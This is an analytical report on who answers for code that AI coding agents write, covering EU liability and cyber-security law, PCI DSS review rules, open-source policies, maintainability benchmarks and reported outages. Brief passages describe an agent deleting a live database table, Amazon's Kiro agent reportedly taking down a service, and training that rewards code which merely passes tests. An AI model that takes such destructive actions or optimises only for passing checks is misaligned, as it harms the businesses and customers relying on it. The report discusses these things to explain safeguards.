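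Liang's case is weaker support than it looks, because he had pleaded guilty to helping design software that cheated emissions tests. The court punished him for taking part in a deception rather than for overlooking a defect. A more senior colleague, Oliver Schmidt, received a longer sentence. An approver who missed an honest mistake is much more likely to lose her job than to go to prison. She would be in a worse position if she had signed knowing that nothing checked for double charges.

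The usual reply to the scapegoat argument is that a company can decide in advance who owns which outcome. In IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* (2025), Nathan Olson of the consultancy Baker Tilly says that AI problems tend to begin with unclear ownership and too much trust. He recommends working out the ways a system can go wrong and naming someone accountable for each. Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2, who says he is not a lawyer, expects companies to be liable, not the AI provider or a single employee, unless the employee was grossly negligent.

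At the shop, one engineer could be responsible for the accuracy of customer charges, with the power to stop releases, change the harness and pay for more tests. She would answer for whether those protections were adequate, not for a line of code she never saw. If another team controls the retry rule and her manager has already promised a release date, she is responsible in name only, because she can't prevent the failure she answers for.

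The company can also narrow what an approval means. An approver can verify that the checks passed and that the change can be rolled back, but not that the code is correct. If the company asks only for the first claim, it can fairly hold the approver accountable for that claim.

### Whether the law has a gap

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* considers StrongDM, which forbids human review of its code, and finds three gaps in the rules:

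- **Liability:** if access-control software fails because of an error no human saw, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller should answer for it.
- **Disclosure:** StrongDM could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software, that other agents tested it against copies of the customer's services, and that the scores were high enough. But no standard defines a sufficient score, and no audit method covers such tests.
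- **Contracts:** the "as is" clauses that once covered the mistakes of human developers now cover software that no human has examined.

The article suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty based on its scenarios or the accuracy of its copies. According to the article, no vendor is known to offer one, partly because insurers have no category for such software.

The disclosure gap is real, and a buyer can do little about it alone. The article seems to overstate the liability gap, at least about who pays. It argues that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work, but a court can hold a company liable for a product without finding an employee who examined it.

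A German court took a similar position in June 2026 when it held Google liable for AI-written summaries in its search results, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries themselves, and treated them as an expression of Google's own business. The case concerned published statements, not faulty software, so it is only weak evidence of how courts might treat unread code.

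Contracts matter more between businesses. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Broke the Software Contract* describes vendors that supply AI output "as is" and make the customer responsible for validating it. If the shop accepted such terms from the provider of its coding agent, it would probably struggle to recover the €24,000, especially since it had not read the code.

### What the EU Product Liability Directive covers

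The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

The manufacturer is liable for a defective product, and this includes a company that has others develop a product and sells it under its own name. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Code is therefore not defective merely because nobody read it, and the manufacturer is liable for defective code even if someone reviewed it carefully.

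The directive covers natural persons only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. The shop's 400 customers lost only money, so they would have to rely on contract or consumer law. If a faulty update to a heating controller let the pipes in a house freeze and burst, the directive would apply.

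A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is objective, so it isn't enough that the company's own agents found nothing. A defect that an ordinary reviewer would have noticed is unlikely to qualify. A manufacturer also can't escape liability because the defect arose after the sale, if it came from a software update within the manufacturer's control. A contract can't limit liability to the injured person, so "as is" clauses have no effect in these cases.

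Poor records can hurt a company in court. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company may rebut these presumptions, but a log showing that the checks passed will not be enough.

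The legal scholar Jim Dempsey has proposed basing liability on the product but granting a safe harbour, or legal protection, that depends on the development process, according to Schneier on Security's *On Software Liabilities*. Under such a rule, well-documented automatic checks could protect a company even when they missed a defect. The EU directive offers no general protection of this kind.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

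The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for hardware and software products. The annex that Springlex (2024) reproduces requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and to "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. Manufacturers must also draw up technical documentation. These provisions don't require a person to read each code change, and a team could meet them with automatic tests and periodic reviews if these were effective.

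Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as Microchip's *In Case of Incident* notes. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A team that has never read the affected code will have to find out quickly which versions contain the fault.

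The Act applies to products and the online services they depend on, so it would not cover the shop's website as such. It would probably cover an app that the shop distributes to customers.

### Whether automated review satisfies PCI DSS 6.2.3

Companies that handle payment cards must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the card industry enforces through contracts. Requirement 6.2.3 covers bespoke and custom software, meaning programs that a company develops itself or has others develop for it. As worded in WithPCI's *Bespoke and custom software is reviewed prior to being released into production*, the requirement calls for a code review before release. The review must check the code against secure coding guidelines and look for existing and emerging vulnerabilities, and the company must make any corrections before release.

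A note to requirement 6.2.3 allows companies to use "manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", so automated review can satisfy the requirement. The next clause, 6.2.3.1, applies only to companies that choose manual review. WithPCI's *If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces this clause, which requires a knowledgeable reviewer who did not write the code, as well as management approval. The manager can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the change.

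The wording does not specify whether a language model that reviews another model's code counts as an automated process. If a company relies on such a review, it has to persuade an assessor, who examines its written procedures and the evidence that particular changes were reviewed. An agent's approval would be poor evidence if nobody could show that the agent had checked the code against the guidelines. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) states that AI can't replace the human assessor.

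A separate requirement, 6.5.4, separates development roles from roles in the live system. According to WithPCI's *Roles and functions are separated between production and pre-production environments*, its purpose is to ensure that companies deploy only reviewed and approved changes. Small teams can use additional procedures instead of separating roles. A team that drops manual review therefore still needs a controlled release process.

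Many organisations have stricter rules of their own. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy* requires people other than the author to review changes. A Stanford team that switched to automated review could comply with PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3 and still break that policy. The PCI DSS standard may also change, since the council collected comments on the current version in June and July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

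Complying with Requirement 6.2.3 would not necessarily have prevented the shop's double charges. The requirement covers security vulnerabilities, and code without any can still charge customers twice.

### Two-party review and separation of duties

The highest source-code level of SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software against tampering, requires two trusted persons to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised. The author can be one of the two. If an agent submits the change under its own account, two people must approve it, and reviewing agents don't count towards the two. The rule guards against a single dishonest insider or stolen account.

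Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of listed companies to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work, but it does not mention code review. Companies commonly meet this requirement in part by separating duties, so that no one person can write, approve and release a change to the accounting software. At companies above a certain size, an outside auditor also judges whether the controls are adequate. As a precaution, Meta keeps code covered by the Act out of its automatic approval system, though the Act does not explicitly require this.

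Agents make it easy to separate duties in name only. One agent might write a change, another approve it and a third release it, each with its own account. But an engineer who can rewrite the instructions of all three controls the whole process. To separate the duties properly, the company has to give somebody else control over the reviewing agent and the release rules.

| Rule | Must a person approve each change? | What it requires instead or as well |
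|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Compensation for defective products and disclosure of evidence in court |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Effective security tests and reviews, with technical documentation |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3 | Only if the company reviews manually | A review before release, with evidence for an assessor |
| SLSA's highest source level | Yes, two people | Authorised and identifiable participants |
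| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Not stated | A yearly assessment of financial controls |

### How open-source projects assign responsibility

Open-source maintainers often accept code from strangers whom they cannot fire or order to fix the code. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required human involvement.

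The Linux kernel's policy makes the person who submits a change fully responsible for it, including any AI-generated code. The submitter must review all such code and make sure it complies with the licence. Kernel contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. An AI agent may not add this line, because only a human can give the legal certification. A separate "Assisted-by" line records the tool and the model version.

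LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, has a similar rule. Contributors must read and review AI-generated code before they ask anyone else to look at it. They count as its authors, are fully accountable for it and should be able to answer questions about it. LLVM also bars agents from acting in the project's spaces without a person's approval.

Both projects therefore require a person to read each AI-assisted change before the maintainers review it. This protects the maintainers' time from contributors who would submit code they had not looked at. It can't ensure that a contributor will still be around to repair the code a year later. Rahman and colleagues found that, for the same reason, reviewers wanted to see who would own an AI-written change after it was merged.

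People who accept responsibility for a contribution do not usually have to pay for the harm it causes. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into its product is liable if the component makes the product defective.

### The records needed to reconstruct a decision

To explain its double charges, the shop would need to know what it asked for, what the agent did and why the change went out. For each change, it should keep five kinds of record:

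- **The specification:** the exact version the agent used, and who approved it. This would show that nobody had mentioned double charges.
- **The model and harness:** the model's version, its instructions and permissions, and a log of the session. These would reveal the rule about retrying network calls.
- **The checks:** which tests and reviewing agents ran, in which versions, and their full results. A bare "passed" would not show that no test simulated a slow payment company.
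- **The exceptions:** any check that someone skipped, any finding an agent overruled and any escalation, with the reasons.
- **The approver:** who allowed the release, when, what information she had and what her approval was meant to confirm.

The records must also identify who acted. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) warns that when several people share a login, nobody can trace an action to one of them. The same problem arises if all the shop's agents use one account. Each run should have its own identifier, linked to the person or the scheduled task that started it, and the agents should not be able to edit the log.

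The shop has to save the results themselves, because a model can give a different answer on a second run, and its provider may have withdrawn it by then. Under the EU directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation generally expires after ten years. At 1,000 changes a month, ten years of records would cover 120,000 changes. Session logs can contain passwords or customers' data, so the shop would have to remove these before storing the logs for that long.

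A company can test its records before it needs them. It can pick a release at random and ask someone who had no part in it to work out, from the records alone, what the team wanted, which checks the change passed and why the approver allowed it.

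## Failures in use, decaying code and lost understanding

Good records can show why a faulty change went out, but somebody still has to fix the code. If a team has not read its code for months, its agents may be unable to fix it, and its people may no longer know where to start. HumanLayer, a small company that made tools for developers who work with coding agents, ran into this problem.

### HumanLayer's months without reading code

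Horthy (2026), the company's co-founder, says in *Harness Engineering is not Enough* that it went "full lights off" in July 2025. Its people still wrote specifications but stopped reading the code. In Qodo's *Closing the gap* (2026), Horthy describes the approach as writing really good specifications and hoping the model was smart enough. He says there that it began in August and lasted about five months, while Osmani says it lasted about four.

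Eventually the team ran into a fault that the agents couldn't fix, even with better prompts, research and attempts to reproduce it. Horthy had to search through code he had stopped reading months earlier. He also describes the site being down and users being angry, but in the second person, as something that happens to teams like his. He does not identify a particular outage or say how long one lasted.

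The lasting damage was to the code's structure, which made it hard to change one part without breaking another. In November and December 2025, the team threw the code out and rebuilt almost the whole product. Horthy says in Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy* that rebuilding had become easier than repairing everything that was wrong. For about two weeks, his co-founder typed every character by hand to make sure the new foundations were sound.

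A human reviewer would plausibly have caught some of this. Horthy complains of error handling around code that doesn't need it and of objects that call other objects' internal methods, both of which are visible in a diff. But each instance looks tolerable on its own, and a reviewer with 20 other changes waiting might have approved most of them. Regularly reading the changes would more reliably have kept someone familiar enough with the code to start repairing it.

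Horthy has a commercial interest in this story. HumanLayer sold a workspace where engineers review agents' plans and changes together, so it benefited if customers believed that unattended agents cause problems. In November 2026, Factory, a company that makes coding agents, announced that it had bought HumanLayer, and Horthy now works there, according to AI Engineer's *Dex Horthy*. But he had publicly advised people to stop reading code, and admitting that this advice had failed was not obviously good for business.

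The models HumanLayer used also date from 2025. Joe Ruscio, the investor who interviewed Horthy at Heavybit, considers the models released that November a major advance, and HumanLayer was already starting over by then. One team's experience with older models is a reason to look for this kind of failure, but it can't show how often teams with newer models should expect it.

### What training rewards

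Horthy blames the way AI companies train coding models, and concludes that no harness can make up for it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same programming problem many times, automatic tests score the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to successful attempts more likely. He illustrates the scoring with a benchmark task from the Ruby program fastlane, which crashed because it didn't check for a missing value. The model receives the code as it was before a person fixed the fault. The evaluators undo any changes the model makes to the test files, then run the old tests and new ones the model hasn't seen. An attempt succeeds only if all of them pass.

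This procedure does not penalise a fix that makes the program harder to change. The problem may appear months later, when a developer tries to add a feature, and by then it is very hard to trace it to one attempt and lower that attempt's reward. Horthy argues that the same gap limits reviewing agents, because a model that could recognise good code would probably have written it in the first place.

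Horthy's point about reviewing agents is his weakest. Finding a flaw in finished code can be easier than avoiding it, and on the Bun port reviewing agents caught a memory fault that another agent had just written. His account of training rests on inference because AI companies reveal little about how they train their models. He reasons from public benchmarks, which he assumes are structured like the companies' training, and acknowledges that he cannot prove that models have barely improved at keeping code in good condition.

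METR's findings support part of Horthy's argument, since the maintainers it recruited would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. But the maintainers judged single fixes, and his claim is about what happens after dozens of them.

Companies can also grade code on more than test results. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that more than 20 open-source maintainers worked on, with about 40 hours of effort per task. A solution passes only if it meets every criterion a maintainer would require before accepting the change. Cognition sells a coding agent, so its benchmark needs independent checking. Still, a company that can grade code this way for a benchmark could use similar grades in training, so the problem looks solvable, though expensive. Horthy himself accepts that future models may overcome it.

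In *Can software factories actually work?*, PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use a product, argues instead that software factories go wrong by separating the decision about what to build from the work of building it. A person writes a ticket, and an agent with no other knowledge of the problem writes the code. The company thinks agents would design better if they could see how customers use the product, what they complain about and what happens in the live system. It reports that 63% of the lines it changes are in existing files and that fixes are its most common type of commit, at 40%.

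More context could help with some design decisions. If the online shop's agent knew that customers kept asking for refunds to gift cards, it might write the refund function so that this option would be easy to add. It is less clear why knowing about customers would stop an agent from adding needless error handling. PostHog is building a product to supply this context but offers no measurements showing that the resulting code is easier to maintain. In its own work, agents write about 70% of pull requests and people skim at least 80% of those, so the company has not tested its idea without human review.

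PostHog also quotes a test of code quality that Horthy proposed. Evaluators would reveal a specification one piece at a time and check whether the code passes at every stage. An agent that made a poor design decision early on would have to keep working with it, and the resulting problems would appear within hours instead of months.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier benchmark of this kind. It divides 36 programming problems into 196 checkpoints. An agent writes a program for the first checkpoint, then has to extend its own code to meet new requirements. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text patterns. Later checkpoints add two more languages, searches by code structure, automatic corrections and finally three further languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific rules throughout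 its first version will have to rewrite much of it.

The specification describes only the program's external behavior. The agent chooses the internal design and never sees the tests. It also starts each checkpoint with no memory of the earlier conversation, so it has to work from the code alone.

None of the 15 models in the paper completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, fully passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%), meaning it passed the new tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. Across the models, programs passed the tests of their main functions at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end.

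These figures measure more than maintenance. GPT-5.5 passed the new tests at 55 checkpoints, so at the other 141 it failed the current requirements, whether or not it still met the earlier ones. Many of those failures may have come from unusual cases that the agent overlooked, since it passed the tests of the main functions at about 131 checkpoints. Later requirements may also be harder than early ones. At 26 checkpoints, the agent met the new requirements but failed a test from an earlier stage. This is closer to what Horthy describes, but the fault could still be an old mistake that the agent never corrected.

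Orlanski and colleagues therefore also measured the code itself. Their measure of "erosion" uses cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through a function, which grows with every condition the programmer adds. They give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose the shop's refund function has a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 160. The rest of the program is ten small functions with a mass of 16 each, so erosion is 160/320, or 50%. If an agent adds gift cards by inserting more conditions into the refund function, and this raises its complexity to 24 and its length to 144 lines, the function's mass rises to 288 and erosion rises to 64%. If the agent instead writes a separate function with a complexity of 8 and 49 lines, erosion falls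 to 43%.

A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts.

Neither measure shows how long the next change will take. A function with many conditions is sometimes the clearest solution, and an agent could lower its erosion score by splitting one tangled function into five tangled pieces. The comparison with human open-source projects is also rough, because those projects developed under different conditions from the agents' programs, which were new and written quickly as requirements changed.

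When Orlanski and colleagues asked for good code in the prompt, the agents' initial programs were up to about a third less verbose, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate as without the request. The instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points. This supports Horthy's view that asking for quality is not enough. It does not test his broader claim that no harness can help, because a team can also enforce a limit on complexity with an automatic check, as OpenAI's engineers did with their architecture rules.

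Results for newer models are mixed. The table shows selected runs from the November 2026 leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, at the highest effort setting listed for each model.

| Model | All tests passed | New tests passed | Main functions passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
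| Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra fully passed 32 checkpoints, only three more than GPT-5.5. Its code was half as verbose but somewhat more eroded. Opus 5.5 fully passed slightly more checkpoints at medium effort than at the highest setting, and it cost $0.99 per checkpoint instead of $4.17, but its erosion score was higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.50. Horthy is therefore right that progress on this kind of work has been slow by the strictest score, but the fall in verbosity shows that models can improve in how they write code as well as in whether it works.

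### Agents that maintain other people's code

Most companies will have agents work on an existing program rather than start a new one. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such work with 100 tasks from 68 real Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the goal is to pass the tests of a later version. Human developers took an average of 233 days and 71 commits to get from one version to the other.

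An "architect" agent reads the failing tests and the code, then writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. The tests then run again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

Chen and colleagues score each round by how much of the gap the agents have closed. If the old version passes 50 tests and the later version 100, a program that passes 75 scores 0.5. If the agents break ten of the original 50 and gain none, the score is −0.2, because they have lost a fifth of what worked. The total score for a task is an average that can give later rounds more weight:

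score = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

Here aᵢ is the score in round i, and γ sets the extra weight. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 over three rounds, while another scores 0.6 every time. With γ = 1, both average 0.6. With γ = 2, the improving pair gets 0.77 and the other still gets 0.6. As γ rose, the MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT models dropped in the ranking, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models moved up. The Claude models did well at every setting.

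The result most relevant to unread code is that most of the 20 models avoided regressions throughout in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. This is less alarming than it sounds because small risks add up over many rounds. If a task takes 20 rounds and each round has a 7% chance of breaking something, an agent will finish without a regression only 23% of the time (0.93²⁰). To reach 50%, it would need to cut the risk to about 3.4% per round. An agent may also repair in a later round what it broke earlier, and human developers break tests too.

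Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' successful solutions with the human ones. The code from 15 of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as naming and line length, better than the human code. But the code from all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, a combined measure that takes complexity into account. Hurried reviewers tend to let through code that is tidy on the surface but tangled in structure.

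Within each provider, newer models always scored higher overall, and models released in 2026 made the largest gains. That weakens Horthy's claim that models have barely improved at maintenance. However, Orlanski and colleagues object to benchmarks built on existing projects, because the agents inherit a human design and never face the consequences of their own early decisions. The tests also give the architect a detailed list of what is missing, which a team adding features for its customers does not have. Both benchmarks fit a moderate version of Horthy's claim, in which agents left alone tend to make their own code more tangled, but newer models are better at keeping an existing program working when they have good tests to guide them.

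### How comprehension debt lengthens repairs

Tangled code slows both agents and people. Comprehension debt is a separate problem, because even well-structured code takes time to learn. Osmani expects the consequences to go unnoticed until the team needs someone who knows the code.

Suppose the shop has 100 faults in a year. Agents fix 95 of them in 20 minutes each and fail on the other five. An engineer who knows the code needs three hours for each of those five, so the repairs take about 47 hours in total. An engineer who has never read the code first has to learn how the checkout works and which parts depend on it. If that brings each repair to 24 hours, the total rises to about 152 hours. The agents' success rate is still 95%, so it would not show the difference, but customers would notice because the checkout might stay broken for days instead of an afternoon.

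A second-hand story from Ruscio suggests how large the gap can be. Some experienced founders had a model generate the configuration for their cloud servers, which took about a day. They expected to review it in a day or two but spent three weeks taking it apart, and the version they kept was about 20% of the original size. Ruscio gives no details that would let anyone check the story. But the founders were working in fairly easy conditions, since the code was at most a few weeks old and they were not under pressure to end an outage.

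Defenders of unread code reasonably answer that nobody understands the whole of a large program, and that the people who wrote it often leave. An agent can read unfamiliar code in minutes and explain it to an engineer. After HumanLayer brought code review back, it had an agent write a short description of how the relevant part of the system worked, which a person checked before anyone planned a change. The agent wrote a new description each time, so it didn't go out of date as ordinary documentation does.

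This works only if the agent's description is right and covers what matters. AI Engineer describes an attempt by Horthy and a collaborator to remove Hadoop, a large dependency, from the program Parquet-Java. Once they understood how the parts fitted together, they discarded the agents' research and plans and returned to a whiteboard. In an emergency, the agent's description is also least dependable when it is needed, since a person usually takes over because the agent has misunderstood something.

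A team can instead keep up its understanding through design work. Osmani recommends reading a plan of about 200 lines before an agent starts, which is much quicker than working out the same decisions from 2,000 lines of code. The summary of Horthy's Qodo interview claims that such a document cuts the share of pull requests that need rework from 50% to under 5%, but it gives no data, and both Qodo and HumanLayer sold tools for this kind of work. HumanLayer's own trial showed that an agent can follow an approved plan and still write code that is hard to change. For large changes, Horthy now reviews a further level of detail, including data types and how functions call one another.

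Knowing a particular program is different from knowing how to program. HumanLayer was able to recover because its co-founder could write the foundations by hand. An engineer who had learned mainly by supervising agents might have understood the problem equally well but been unable to write them. Bainbridge saw the same danger in automated plants. A team can rebuild its knowledge of one program in weeks, as the founders in Ruscio's story did. Replacing lost skill takes much longer, and the team may not notice the loss until an agent fails.

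### Bugs, incidents and security faults

HumanLayer is one company, so it helps to know whether incidents have risen more widely. Horthy (2026), in *Why Software Factories Fail*, cites a report by Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. The report uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, and associates high use of AI with these changes:

| Measure | Change with high AI adoption |
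|---|---|
| Review comments per pull request | +25% |
| Pull requests that skip review entirely | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

The two figures for incidents are hard to reconcile with the report's headline finding that teams produce more. If incidents per month rose to 1.58 times their earlier level and incidents per pull request to 3.43 times, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet the figures for bugs imply about 20% more pull requests per developer. The way Faros averaged results across teams may explain the mismatch, but the 242.7% increase in incidents per pull request does not measure the change in total risk.

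Even the more plausible figures show only an association. Companies that adopted AI heavily may also have hired quickly, started new products or begun recording bugs more carefully. More pull requests also skipped review in the same data, so missing review could explain part of the increase, but so could larger changes or poorer tests. He and colleagues found no matching rise in reverts, though reverts are a coarser measure.

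Faros counts security events as incidents, along with outages and other failures that customers notice. This count is a poor measure of vulnerabilities, because a vulnerability that nobody has exploited causes no incident. To learn whether agents write less secure code than people do, researchers have to use the same method to examine code that each wrote for comparable tasks. The result will also depend on the agents' instructions, since Dhuri's standing rules reduced the number of serious issues that a scanner found.

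Scanners recognise known patterns, such as a password stored in the code. They are much less useful when the fault depends on what the business intended. Suppose an agent adds a page where the shop's customers can download their invoices, and any customer can see a stranger's invoice by changing the number in the page's address. The code contains no pattern that a scanner would recognise, and a test in which each customer opens her own invoice will pass. A human reviewer would find the fault quickly if they asked who is allowed to open the page. A reviewing agent told to ask that question would also find it, and a specification that forbids customers from seeing one another's data would prevent it. A team that has dropped human review has to make sure that one of these other safeguards is in place.

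### Amazon's outages

The failures at Amazon in late 2025 and early 2026 became the best-known warnings about coding agents. Horthy shows two news reports about them, which he took from a talk in which the developer Mario Zechner urged teams to slow down.

The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, had taken down an Amazon service in December. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". Several employees told the newspaper that this was the second time in recent months that one of the company's AI tools had been at the centre of a disruption.

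Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's headline can both be true. Suppose an engineer at the shop gives an agent full access to the live database and asks it to repair a damaged table. The agent deletes the table and recreates it, and customers can't order for several hours. The agent chose a destructive action, and the engineer had given it enough access to do so without approval. A careless person with the same access could have caused the same outage. To prevent another, the shop should restrict that access, whether it blames the agent or the engineer.

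A reviewer might notice the fault behind such a failure if the agent submits its change as a pull request. But if the agent acts directly on a live system, there is no diff to review, so a team that reads every line of its code is just as exposed as one that doesn't. The team would need a person to approve the command, and Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests that this is weak protection by itself. Removing the agent's permission to delete live data would be safer than relying on someone to notice the request.

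In the second report, Business Insider said that Amazon had ordered a 90-day reset after "code mishaps" caused millions of lost orders. Zechner used the report in a talk about the damage done by coding agents, but its headline does not mention AI. A person can also write a change that loses orders, and a missing approval lets that change through too. Blaming AI authorship would require evidence that agents' changes fail more often than people's under the same testing and approval rules.

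A reviewer who knew the ordering system might have caught this kind of fault, just as one might have asked about the shop's second refund. But lost orders are among the easiest failures to detect automatically, because the number of completed orders drops as soon as the fault goes live. A staged release with an automatic check on that number could have stopped the change after it reached a small share of customers, whether a person or an agent had written the code.
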